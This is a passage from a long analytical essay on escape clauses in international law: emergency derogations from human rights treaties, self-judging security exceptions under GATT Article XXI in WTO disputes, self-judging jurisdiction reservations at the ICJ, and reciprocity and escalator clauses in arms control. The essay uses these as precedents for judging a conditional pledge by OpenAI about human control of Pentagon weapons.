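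When the case reached Strasbourg in 2009, the margin of appreciation worked against the government. The margin belonged to the national authorities as a whole, including the judges who had ruled against the ministers. The Court held that it should depart from the conclusion of a country's highest court only if that court had misapplied Article 15 or reached a manifestly unreasonable result.

### Which governments derogate, and why

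Court cases are a poor sample of what governments do, because they include only governments that someone managed to sue. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) offers a broader count, covering every derogation notice the researchers could find under the ICCPR and the European and American human rights conventions. There were 586 notices from 33 states, and Peru alone had filed 264. The statistical analysis covers 1977 to 2007 and identifies 1,193 cases in which a treaty party had an emergency in a given year and so could have derogated. Governments did so in about a fifth of them.

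The governments that derogated were disproportionately stable democracies and countries whose courts can overrule the executive. Each characteristic roughly doubled the odds of a derogation, after controls for political violence, population, income and the time since the last derogation. When countries were split into four groups by these two characteristics, courts mattered more than elections. Stable democracies without such a court had about a seventh of the odds of stable democracies with one, and did not differ detectably from less democratic countries with weak courts. The measure of court strength covers only a court's formal power to review the executive, not its willingness to use that power. Dependence on American or European aid and trade made no difference, and neither did the number of human rights treaties a country had joined.

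Hafner-Burton and her colleagues conclude that governments use derogations to address audiences at home. A government facing a crisis expects voters and judges to challenge restrictions on their rights, and it can persuade them to hold off for a while by issuing a formal notice that names the rights and gives an end date. The notice also gives them a standard to use against the government later. If it covers freedom of assembly in one region for twelve months, anyone can see that arresting protesters in another region or in the thirteenth month falls outside it. A government that fears neither voters nor judges gains little from such a notice and can violate the treaty without one.

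The content of the notices supports this explanation. The share that gave an expected duration was about 30 percentage points higher where courts could review the executive. So the penalty for derogating comes from voters and judges at home, not from treaty partners as in trade agreements, and it is a real penalty only where those voters and judges have some power.

### Whether abuse rises during derogations

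A derogation should leave non-derogable rights intact, so whether governments respect those rights during one is a good test of whether the treaty constrains them. Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, used a global sample for 1981 to 2008 to test whether governments violated particular rights more often while a notified derogation was in force. Autocracies violated both derogable and non-derogable rights more often. Anocracies, which mix democratic and autocratic features, violated some rights of each kind more often. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. Neumayer concludes that the ICCPR fails to protect non-derogable rights in the countries where they most need protection.

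The design cannot show that derogating made matters worse, because governments derogate during insurgencies and coups, when abuse would probably have increased anyway. But rights that are supposed to hold in any emergency did not hold in these, and that is a failure whatever caused the abuse. The result for democracies could mean that the treaty restrained them or that they had no wish to torture anyone. *An Umbrella With Holes* (Richards and Clay 2012) examined seven non-derogable rights during declared emergencies in 195 countries between 1996 and 2004, and later researchers cite it as evidence that governments respected these rights no better than derogable ones.

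### Emergencies since 2015

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, derogated from both treaties, and extended the emergency repeatedly until November 2017. By then it had passed a counter-terrorism law that carried several of the emergency powers, in modified form, into ordinary law. Within weeks of the attacks, officials were using the powers for a different purpose, confining people to their homes on suspicion of planning violence at a climate summit. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on such orders in *Domenjoud v. France* in May 2024. That is still the newest ruling in the latest version of the Court's *Article 15* list, dated August 2026.

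Turkey derogated after the failed coup of July 2016 and kept its emergency in force for two years. The Court accepted that there was an emergency but repeatedly refused to let it excuse particular measures. Several cases concerned people jailed before trial without real evidence. Turkish law required strong suspicion for such detention both before and during the emergency, so the Court held that these detentions were not emergency measures and the derogation did not apply. In another case it was prepared to accept a simplified procedure for dismissing civil servants involved in the coup, but not the Turkish courts' failure to examine a dismissed man's arguments. Most of the rulings came after the emergency had ended, and Turkey did not always obey them. It kept Osman Kavala, a businessman and activist, in prison after the Court called for his release in 2019, and in 2022 the Court found that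 Turkey had failed to comply.

Ukraine had already derogated in June 2015 because of the fighting in its east. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine declared martial law and notified both treaty bodies again. Its parliament then renewed martial law repeatedly, usually for 90 days at a time. No one seriously doubts that this emergency threatens the life of the nation, so Ukraine's derogation is mainly useful for learning whether rights are restored afterwards.

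Covid-19 produced the largest natural experiment in derogation. Comstock found that states sent the UN more derogations from the ICCPR in 2020 than in any earlier year, and over twice as many as in 2019. Using more than 70,000 daily country observations, she found that World Health Organization statements and the global death toll predicted whether a country derogated, but its own cases and deaths generally did not. This fits poorly with a legal test based on the threat to each particular nation, though a government could reasonably act before the virus reached it.

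In Europe, ten states notified derogations in March and April 2020. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) lists withdrawal dates for nine of them, all within seven months. Latvia and Moldova later derogated again for short periods. Georgia was still filing notices in January 2022.

*Pandemic Pass?* (2024), a study by Suparna Chaudhry, Audrey Comstock and Andrew Heiss, compared governments that derogated from the ICCPR with those that did not, in 139 countries over the first 15 months of the pandemic. Derogating governments imposed tougher restrictions and were, for example, 23 to 25 percentage points more likely to close public transport. They were also more careful about time limits, with an estimated 86% to 89% probability of having no problem with them, compared with 66% for the rest. On discrimination, the gap was only four or five points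 and had vanished by June 2021. The analysis found no measurable difference in respect for non-derogable rights, although the abstract suggests that derogating governments did better. A plausible reason, which the study offers, is that ministers write the notices while police officers, who have no training in international law, enforce the rules.

They do not claim that derogating caused the better behavior, and it may well not have. A government that plans to lift its restrictions on time has little reason not to say so in a notice. Like the IMF's Article VIII in von Stein's account, the notice may mostly identify governments that would have behaved well without it.

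### Emergencies without notice and emergencies without end

Most governments that suspend rights never send a notice. Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss (2022) found in *Pandemic Pass* that 74 parties to the ICCPR had declared a Covid emergency without derogating, and only 18 had derogated. Some of the 74 did not need to derogate, because the treaty allows ordinary limits on movement and assembly to protect public health. But governments were also failing to give notice before Covid. In 2001 the UN Human Rights Committee complained that it sometimes learned of a state of emergency only by chance, while reading a government's routine report.

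Egypt and Syria kept emergencies in force for decades, Syria's from 1963 to 2011, yet neither is among the 33 derogating states that Hafner-Burton and her colleagues list. Avoiding a formal notice of derogation did not make their emergency measures lawful under the ICCPR, but they faced few consequences because neither had an independent domestic court to rule against it.

States have also not used derogations for military operations abroad. According to the European Court of Human Rights, no state had derogated for such an operation up to 2023. The United Kingdom had not done so when its forces interned an Iraqi man in 2003, on a ground missing from the Convention's list of permitted detentions. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), the Court nonetheless found that no derogation had been necessary, because it read the list in light of the Geneva Conventions, which allow internment in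 war. So in the circumstances closest to those of a weapons pledge, governments have acted without giving notice of a derogation, and the Court has accepted this.

Requiring notice does not keep emergencies short either. The Court has never held that an emergency must be temporary, and it accepted the one in Northern Ireland for decades. Israel has had a derogation from the ICCPR in force since 1991. A time limit can mean little when the government that benefits from an emergency also renews it. Peru's constitution, for example, caps an emergency at 60 days but allows a new declaration, and between 1983 and 1992 Peru filed an average of 16.5 derogations a year.

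Hafner-Burton and her colleagues found that stable democracies and countries with strong courts seldom derogated for long unless political violence was extreme. In their data, only Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom had both features and derogated for five or more consecutive years. Some of these governments narrowed their derogations over time. Turkey suspended several rights in ten provinces in 1990 and by May 1992 had restored all but one of them.

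### Which safeguards did the work

Giving notice of a derogation did little by itself. Four in five governments sent no notice, the United Kingdom used one in 1988 to continue its existing practice, and autocracies that sent one abused more people afterwards. A notice gives judges and opponents a dated text to compare with what officials do, so its value depends on whether those judges and opponents can act.

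The evidence for time limits is somewhat better. They were associated with shorter Covid measures, though probably in large part because the governments that set them already intended to end the measures. They worked best where someone other than the executive had to agree to an extension, as Parliament would have had to do for the Belmarsh powers. In Peru, where the president could simply declare the emergency again, they mostly just added paperwork.

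Courts did more than either, and national courts did more than international ones. The European Court of Human Rights seldom questioned a government's claim that there was an emergency, and it often ruled on measures only after they had ended. The House of Lords ruled while the men were still in detention, and within three months the power to detain them had ended. Judges had this effect only where governments usually obeyed them.

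The core of rights that states cannot suspend held where courts enforced it and failed in the autocracies that Neumayer studied. The strongest example comes from the events behind the Belmarsh case. In *Chahal*, the British government asked the European Court of Human Rights to let national security count against the ban on sending people to be tortured, and the Court refused. Five years later, after the September 2001 attacks, the government badly wanted to deport foreign terrorism suspects but still did not send them to places where they risked torture. Instead, it derogated from the right to liberty, which it could suspend.

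## Security exceptions that a state judges for itself

Self-judging exceptions seem to let the government that wants to use them decide whether they apply. By contrast, when a government derogates from the European Convention on Human Rights because of an emergency, the Court in Strasbourg makes the final decision on whether one exists. The best-known self-judging exception is Article XXI of GATT, the trade agreement that WTO members still apply. It is the closest treaty equivalent of a pledge whose condition the promisor controls, as the Pentagon controls its own weapons policy.

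### What "which it considers" covers

Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

If the text allowed only "necessary" actions, a judge could ask whether an action was necessary. With the words "which it considers", the question becomes what the government believes, which is much harder for anyone else to answer. It is less clear how much those words cover. They might apply only to whether the action is necessary, or also to which security interests are essential, or even to whether there is a war or an emergency at all, in which case a government could meet every condition by asserting that it has.

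The American officials who drafted the clause in 1947 disagreed about how much of it each state should judge for itself. The first panel to interpret Article XXI, in the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), drew on a study of the delegation's internal minutes. The War Department's representative wanted every member to have the power to interpret the exception for itself. Opponents expected other countries to abuse that power, and one would rather have abandoned the whole charter than let governments use security as a pretext to escape it. The opponents won a vote, and the delegation proposed wording that they understood to let a government judge only whether its action was necessary. Three weeks later an American delegate told the conference in Geneva that a looser exception "would permit anything under the sun".

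### One embargo under two exceptions

In May 1985 the Reagan administration banned trade with Nicaragua, whose left-wing Sandinista government was fighting American-backed rebels. Nicaragua challenged the embargo at GATT and at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states.

The ICJ claim rested on a 1956 friendship treaty, which also had a security exception. The exception covered measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, but lacked Article XXI's words "which it considers". The judges concluded from this difference that it was for them to decide what was necessary. Washington had been criticizing Nicaragua's policies for years, and the judges saw no evidence that those policies had become a threat in May 1985. According to the ICJ's summary of the 1986 judgment, they held by twelve votes to three that the embargo and American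 attacks on Nicaraguan territory breached the treaty.

The United States agreed to a GATT panel, the small group of experts that hears a trade dispute, only on terms of reference that barred the panel from judging "the validity of or motivation for" the American use of Article XXI (GATT 1986). The panel therefore found the United States neither in compliance nor in breach. Nicaragua blocked the members from adopting the report, which had not settled the dispute.

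The missing words do not explain the whole difference between the two cases. The United States had negotiated terms that kept the GATT panel from ruling on the security exception. At the time, an accused government could block a panel altogether, so it could also dictate the panel's terms. The stricter clause in the friendship treaty did not restore Nicaragua's trade either. The United States withdrew from the ICJ case in January 1985, gave notice to end the treaty, withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the Court's judgment. It lifted the embargo in March 1990, after the Sandinistas had lost an election.

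### Forty years of occasional use

The panel in the Russian case also surveyed how governments had used Article XXI since 1949. That year GATT's members rejected a Czechoslovak complaint about American export controls by 17 votes to 1, and the United Kingdom said that every country must be the judge "in the last resort" of its own security. Most later disputes arose from wars or acute political crises. For example, the European Communities (the predecessor of the EU), Canada and Australia stopped imports from Argentina during the 1982 Falklands war, and the Communities suspended trade preferences for Yugoslavia in 1991 as it broke apart.

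A few uses of the exception looked more like ordinary protectionism. In 1951 Congress restricted dairy imports on security grounds, and Canada and Denmark objected that cheese had little to do with national security. The American government admitted that it had breached GATT. In return, GATT's members let the Netherlands cap its imports of American wheat flour, and renewed that permission every year until 1959. In 1970 the United States defended its oil import quotas under Article XXI. Austria did the same for its restrictions on penicillin, which it kept until 1990 to preserve a local supply. Sweden introduced quotas on shoes in 1975, arguing that it would need its own shoemakers in a war, but dropped them for leather and plastic shoes two years later.

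The survey probably makes governments look more restrained than they were, because the panel that compiled it left out security measures that members notified but nobody debated. Even when a dispute went further, no ruling followed. In 1999 Nicaragua taxed Honduran and Colombian goods because of a disagreement over a maritime boundary. Colombia obtained a panel, but its members were never appointed.

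### Good faith in *Djibouti v. France*

A court can accept that a government judges for itself whether an exception applies and still ask whether it judged honestly, as the ICJ did in 2008. Djibouti had asked France for its investigation file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found in Djibouti in 1995. Under a treaty between the two countries, France could refuse if it considered that handing over the file was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained material from the intelligence services.

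The ICJ held that this wording gave France very wide discretion, but that France had to exercise it in good faith, as with any treaty. It read the investigating judge's reasons, found them to be of a kind the treaty allowed, and upheld the refusal. It still found a breach, because the treaty required a government to give reasons for refusing and France had given Djibouti none. The Court did not order France to hand over the file or to pay compensation.

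In reviewing for good faith, the judges thus faulted the failure to explain but left the decision itself alone. They would presumably reject an openly dishonest reason, but most governments can find a respectable one, and judges see mainly what the government chooses to show them.

### What WTO panels have been willing to review

From January 2016, Russia barred Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the Russian-Ukrainian border by road or rail. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia answered that a panel could only note that Russia had invoked Article XXI.

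The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three descriptions in the clause limit a government's discretion, and that they would be pointless if the government alone decided whether they applied. A WTO member's duties would then rest on a "potestative condition", one that a party can satisfy or defeat at will. A panel therefore decides for itself whether there is an emergency, which has to be an armed conflict or something near one, such as a latent conflict, a crisis or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes alone do not qualify.

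The government judges the rest, but must do so in good faith. It must describe its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and the further the situation is from war, the more detail it must give. The measures must also be a plausible way to protect those interests. Russia easily met these requirements. The panel found that an emergency had existed in Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014 and treated who had caused it as irrelevant. Russia never spelled out which interests it was protecting, but its references to the security of the border were enough. Ukraine did not appeal. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a 2021 article, found economic motives behind the transit bans, so the test may be quite permissive.

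In 2020 a WTO panel rejected part of Saudi Arabia's security defence in a dispute with Qatar. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar in June 2017. It then prevented beIN, a Qatari sports broadcaster, from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect its copyrights, and failed to prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that was selling beIN's broadcasts. Qatar complained under the WTO agreement on intellectual property, which has a security exception in the same words as Article XXI. The panel followed the approach of the Russian case. It accepted that there was an emergency and that keeping Qataris away from Saudi lawyers could plausibly be part of a policy of ending all contact. It found no such connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute beoutQ. Saudi Arabia appealed the part it had lost, and the two governments ended the case in 2022, after restoring relations.

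The United States failed at an earlier step. In March 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum under Section 232, a provision of a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. Nine WTO members complained, and Mexico, Canada and the European Union settled, according to the Wilson Center's *Recent WTO Ruling Against the United States Highlights Challenges in Dispute Resolution*. Panels ruled on the complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey on 9 December 2022. The United States based its defence largely on worldwide overcapacity in steelmaking. In the Chinese case, the panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations, so Article XXI could not excuse the tariffs (WTO, 2022). Third World Network reported the same finding in all four cases. Later that month another panel ruled against an American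 requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". It accepted that relations were tense, but not that the tension was grave enough to be an emergency in international relations.

In *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024) object that the panels concentrate on when a government may act and pay much less attention to what it does. This approach works fairly well for steel in peacetime, but it offers little protection to a promise about weapons. Such a promise matters most during a war, when a government easily passes the emergency test and then has to show only that its measures are plausible.

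### Appeals that nobody can hear

The United States rejected the steel rulings on the day they came out. Third World Network quotes Adam Hodge, an American trade official, as saying that the WTO has "no authority to second-guess" how a member responds to security threats. In the Russian case, American lawyers had argued that there are no legal criteria by which a panel could judge what a government considers essential to its security. The *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, which the Office of the US Trade Representative filed in Norway's steel case, added that the words about war and emergency specify only when an action is taken, not the interests it protects.

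The American position is close to the one the drafting delegation voted down in 1947, but for a long time other governments held similar views. During the Falklands war the European Communities maintained that security measures needed no notification, justification or approval, and Canada denied that GATT was competent to deal with the matter. By the time of the steel cases most governments wanted some review. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the United States as largely alone, and the question as a sticking point in talks on reforming the WTO's dispute system.

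On 26 January 2023 the United States appealed. WTO members adopt a panel's report almost automatically unless one side appeals to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, which suspends adoption until that court decides. But the United States had blocked new appointments to the court for years, and since December 2019 the court has had too few members to hear a case. A losing government can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing. Kobayashi (2024), in a case summary for Japan's trade ministry, notes that the report in China's case remained unadopted for this reason. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a trade-law blog post published on the day of the Russian ruling, correctly predicted that the United States would probably ignore a defeat over steel, but its writer wrongly expected the United States to have no trouble showing an emergency.

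Several countries had retaliated in 2018 without waiting for a ruling, arguing that the tariffs were really safeguards under Article XIX, GATT's ordinary escape clause. In 2023 a panel ruled against China's retaliation because the United States had acted under the security exception, not Article XIX. China appealed, with the same result. By invoking the security exception, the United States thus denied other countries the right to retaliate that Article XIX would have given them, even though other panels had found that the exception did not apply.

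The dispute grew in 2025, when the second Trump administration raised the steel and aluminum tariffs to 50% and extended the Section 232 tariffs to cars, copper and lumber. World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* reports that the United States still defends its steel tariffs under Article XXI and that India still regards them as safeguards. When China, Canada and Brazil complained about other American tariffs that year, the United States again answered that a panel cannot review questions of national security.

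In February 2026 the US Supreme Court stopped some of these tariffs, ruling that the emergency powers law behind the broadest of them did not authorize tariffs. The steel tariffs stayed in place because they rest on Section 232. As with derogations, a national court stopped measures that an international one could not, though only by interpreting a national statute.

### Reservations that an opponent could borrow

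Countries can accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, which lets any other country that has done the same sue them. The United States did this in August 1946, but excluded matters within its domestic jurisdiction. Senator Tom Connally of Texas had the Senate add the words "as determined by the United States of America" to that exclusion. The government could then try to end almost any case against it by declaring the subject domestic.

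Other countries copied the Connally reservation, among them France, Mexico, Liberia, South Africa and India. France soon regretted it. In 1955 it sued Norway on behalf of French citizens who held Norwegian bonds and wanted them repaid at their value in gold. Norway had accepted the Court's jurisdiction without such a reservation, but a country has to answer a suit only as far as the country suing has accepted the same obligation. Norway could therefore rely on the French reservation as if it were its own, and it told the Court that it considered the loans a domestic matter. In *Norwegian Loans* (1957) the ICJ dismissed the case by twelve votes to three.

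The majority did not consider whether such a reservation was valid, because neither side had disputed its validity. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht considered the question anyway. He reasoned that a party entitled to decide whether it is bound has not taken on a legal obligation, and that the Court's statute leaves disputes about jurisdiction to the Court. He concluded that France's whole acceptance was void and that the case failed for that reason.

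The United States ran into the same problem when it sued Bulgaria in 1957 for shooting down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board. Bulgaria invoked the United States' own Connally reservation against it. In 1960 the United States dropped the case after deciding that it could not ask judges to review Bulgaria's determination while claiming that its own determinations were beyond review. France had given up its reservation in 1959. The United States kept its reservation until it withdrew from the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s, but did not invoke it against Nicaragua.

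These reservations could hurt the states that made them, because an opponent could invoke the same words. OpenAI cannot use its clause against the Pentagon in this way, because the condition concerns only what the Pentagon's rules require of the Pentagon.

### Fear of imitation or lack of occasion

Governments mostly left Article XXI alone for decades. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues describe it as having been practically dormant, and *The Security Exception in WTO Law* attributes this to a "culture of restraint" in both invoking and challenging the exception. In *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception*, Van den Bossche and Akpofure (2020) contrast seventy years of earlier practice with the recent rise in security-based restrictions.

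Governments may have feared that others would copy them. During the 1951 dairy dispute, the American under secretary of agriculture told senators that using the exception to protect a few products would give other countries "a good excuse" to shut out American farm exports. The worry seems reasonable, since other countries copied the Connally reservation and opponents used it.

Or governments may have had little reason to use the exception. The Soviet Union never joined GATT, so the main Cold War rivals had few trade obligations to each other to escape. Governments that wanted ordinary protection could use antidumping duties and voluntary export restraints without claiming a threat to the nation. A government that could block a panel also had little need for a legal defense. Still, governments were sometimes willing to stretch the exception when it suited them, as with American oil and Swedish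 shoes.

Steel is the best comparison because the United States twice had occasion to use the security exception. In 2001 the US Commerce Department investigated whether imports of iron ore and semi-finished steel threatened national security, and concluded that they did not. President George W. Bush imposed steel tariffs the next year under the ordinary escape clause instead. The United States lost at the WTO in November 2003, faced European retaliation, and lifted the tariffs within weeks. In 2018 President Trump used the security exception for the same industry. When the United States lost in 2022, the Biden administration appealed and kept the tariffs. Since the United States had occasion to use the exception in 2001, its choice not to must have another explanation. It could have feared that other states would imitate it, but officials may also have looked for a threat and honestly found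 none.

The disputes that began the recent surge fit the other explanation better. Russia joined the WTO only in 2012 and was in conflict with Ukraine, a fellow member, two years later. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were both members when they broke off relations. These governments had new occasions to use the exception, and fear of imitation is unlikely to have held them back, since each had already cut much of its trade with the other side.

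The steel tariffs suggest that fear of imitation restrains a government only while it values the rules that others might break in return. Imitation was also slow to come. Most trading partners first answered the tariffs with retaliation, settlements and lawsuits, and made no security claims of their own. Then China cited national security when it restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and of several rare earths in 2025. The rare-earth controls soon disrupted American manufacturers, but by then the steel tariffs were seven years old and a different administration had held office in between.

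## Exceptions, reciprocity conditions and withdrawal in arms control

Arms control treaties are the nearest precedent for a human-control pledge because they also ask governments to give up something their armies may badly want in a war. Governments have written escape clauses into these treaties that make a rule depend on what an enemy does, exempt certain purposes or emergencies, or preserve a right to withdraw. Some of these clauses changed what governments did, some only delayed their actions, and some only formalized a decision a government had already made.

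### Poison gas and the enemy's conduct

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but its parties accepted the ban only "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that this phrase makes the Protocol a contract, under which a party attacked with gas may reply with gas, and no party has obligations towards a state that has not joined, a colony or a rebel group. Many governments, including Britain and the Soviet Union, made this explicit when they joined by adding a reciprocity reservation, a statement that the ban binds them only towards states that keep to it. Since the Protocol also left governments free to produce and stockpile gas, it amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

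Britain's pledge under the Geneva Protocol not to use gas was conditional, like OpenAI's clause, but Britain did not control the condition. It could be released from the pledge only if an enemy or an enemy's ally used gas or stayed out of the Protocol, not by revising its own policy.

The main powers in Europe kept the promise with one another throughout the Second World War. Germany, Britain, France, Italy and the Soviet Union were all parties, and none used gas on the battlefield on any significant scale. The Protocol covers only warfare, so it did nothing for the millions of people Germany murdered in gas chambers. The promise also did not protect Ethiopia or China. Italy began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopians in December 1935. Both countries were parties by then and Ethiopia had used no gas, so the reciprocity condition gave Italy no excuse. Italy instead cited Ethiopian atrocities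 and, according to Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*, argued that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation. Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so it had no duty under the Protocol to spare China, and it used gas there repeatedly from 1937.

Neither Ethiopia nor China could reply in kind, which suggests that fear of retaliation protected the European powers and that the reservations only put that fear into legal form. Price and Tannenwald think fear of retaliation explains only part of the record. The United States, which was not yet a party to the Geneva Protocol, did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves on the Pacific islands, although gas would have been very effective there and, in their view, Japan posed no threat of retaliation.

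*A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price 1995) argues that a stigma, which arose partly by accident, helped prevent the use of gas in the Second World War. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned asphyxiating shells mainly because no such weapon existed yet and the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the army's gas warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened the public into demanding a ban. In 1922 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed one through a conference in Washington, although a committee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. That treaty never took effect because France refused to ratify it, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald accept that mutual threats and unprepared armies also helped prevent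 the use of gas in the Second World War, but add that the armies were unprepared largely because the stigma had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter*, compared the rules on gas, submarine attacks against merchant ships and the bombing of civilians by how specific, long-standing and widely accepted each was. These qualities predicted wartime conduct less well than each service's organizational culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to win wars. Germany's army, for example, planned to advance quickly and so had little use for a weapon that contaminates the ground ahead of it.

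The British record favors Legro's account over a purely legal one. In June 1940, with a German invasion apparently near, the head of the army proposed using mustard gas against troops landing on the beaches. Some of his staff objected, but Winston Churchill's government prepared to do it, although using gas first would have breached the Protocol. The invasion never came. When Churchill asked about gas again in July 1944, after German flying bombs began hitting London, his military chiefs advised against it because they doubted it would help and expected retaliation. The promise probably made gas harder to propose, but it did not stop the government from planning to use it first when the need seemed greatest.

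Iraq used gas extensively in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, which under the Geneva Protocol freed Iran to reply with gas. But there is little evidence that Iran did so on any scale. It had few gas weapons for much of the war, and its leaders also cited religious objections.

Later treaties dropped the reciprocity condition. The bans in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 apply in all circumstances, so one state's violation no longer frees the others, and Zanders notes that most parties have withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol. The stricter wording has not stopped every violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

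### The submarine rules

Strict wording did not make the rules on submarine warfare last longer than the ban on gas. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, which normally excluded lifeboats on the open sea. The only exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. The rest of the treaty expired in 1936, but NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces a final clause that kept these rules in force "without limit of time". A separate protocol repeated them word for word in November 1936 and opened them to every country. It has 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, and Germany joined within weeks.

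On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently after mistaking it for a warship. Germany then gradually loosened its submarines' orders, and by August 1940 it was attacking any ship in a wide zone around Britain. The United States, which like Germany was a party to the 1936 London Submarine Protocol, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

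After the war the Nuremberg tribunal tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines. The judgment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces, rejected his argument that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous. The judges held that a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope". They also found that sinking neutral ships in declared zones broke the protocol, which had no exception for such zones. But they declined to convict him for attacks on British merchant ships, which carried guns, reported submarines by radio and had orders to ram them. They did not base his sentence on any of his breaches of the submarine rules, because Britain had ordered its forces in May 1940 to sink every vessel at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.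 The protocol had no reciprocity condition, but the judges in effect applied one in sentencing.

Legro's explanation fits this case well. The German navy had built its strategy around sinking merchant ships with submarines, whereas the British navy had long treated submarines as a minor weapon. The rules also required a submarine to surface, which removed its main protection. The threat of retaliation was weak too, because Britain depended on shipping far more than Germany did. A party kept to the rules, whatever their wording, only while the forbidden method seemed unnecessary or likely to do it more harm than good.

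### The naval escalator clause

The London treaties also limited the size of warships and the tonnage of fleets, and these limits did include an exit. An "escalator clause" let a party exceed them if a country outside the agreement was building ships that threatened its security. Under the 1930 treaty, each party judged this for itself and could go ahead after telling the others its reasons and the size of the increase. The others could then build in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936. Papers Past's *Naval Treaty* reports that the United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers beyond its own limit.

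The 1936 treaty among Britain, France and the United States set a narrower condition. According to the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a party could depart from the limits once a country outside the treaty had authorized, built or acquired a ship that broke them. The party first had to announce exactly how far it would depart and why, then consult the others on keeping the departure small, and wait three months.

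In early 1938 reports reached London and Washington that Japan, which had walked out of the negotiations, was building battleships of 46,000 tons, against a treaty limit of 35,000. Japan refused to confirm or deny the reports, and Britain and the United States invoked the clause at the end of March. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain explained in its note that without an assurance from Japan, it had to treat the reports as substantially correct. France said it would exceed the limit only if another European power did.

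On 30 June the three governments agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons and left the maximum gun size at 16 inches. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on. He said Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for now (Hansard (1938)). Germany signed a similar protocol on the same day.

The battleship *Yamato* was larger than the reports from Japan had indicated, displacing more than 60,000 tons. Japan had given two years' notice in 1934 that it would leave the older Washington naval treaty. It began designing the ship during the notice period but did not lay the keel until November 1937, after the limits had lapsed.

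The escalator clause worked better than most of the exits in this record because a party could invoke it only in response to another country's ship, and the parties had to negotiate how far to exceed the original limit. It delayed the response by only three months, but it kept the other parties within a common limit, and American designers built the *Iowa* class to that limit. An equivalent clause on human control would have let the Pentagon loosen its rules only after an adversary had fielded a particular kind of weapon, and only as far as needed to match it.

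### Chemicals for law enforcement

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, to leave room for ordinary chemistry. A toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if a state holds it, in suitable types and quantities, for industry, medicine or research, for protection against chemical attack, for military uses that do not depend on its toxicity, or for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The convention does not define law enforcement. States must declare the tear gases they keep for riot control, but not the chemicals they keep for other police work, unless these are on the convention's list of the most dangerous agents.

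In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theater where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people. The aerosol ended the siege. It also left 129 hostages dead, according to an American statement published in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Russia called the identity of the chemical a state secret, according to openDemocracy. British government chemists later found traces of two powerful relatives of fentanyl on survivors' clothing and in a urine sample.

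The other parties took nineteen years to close the gap. On 1 December 2021, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, decided by 85 votes to 10 that spraying aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception. The decision had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021). The U.S. State Department, which led the effort, described it as partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes. Russia voted against the decision, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* observes that the countries in the minority may not feel constrained by it.

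A majority cannot make Russia accept its reading of the treaty. But because of the decision, Russia could no longer claim that the treaty's meaning was open. The parties made the decision as a group, and most of them gained nothing from a wide exception.

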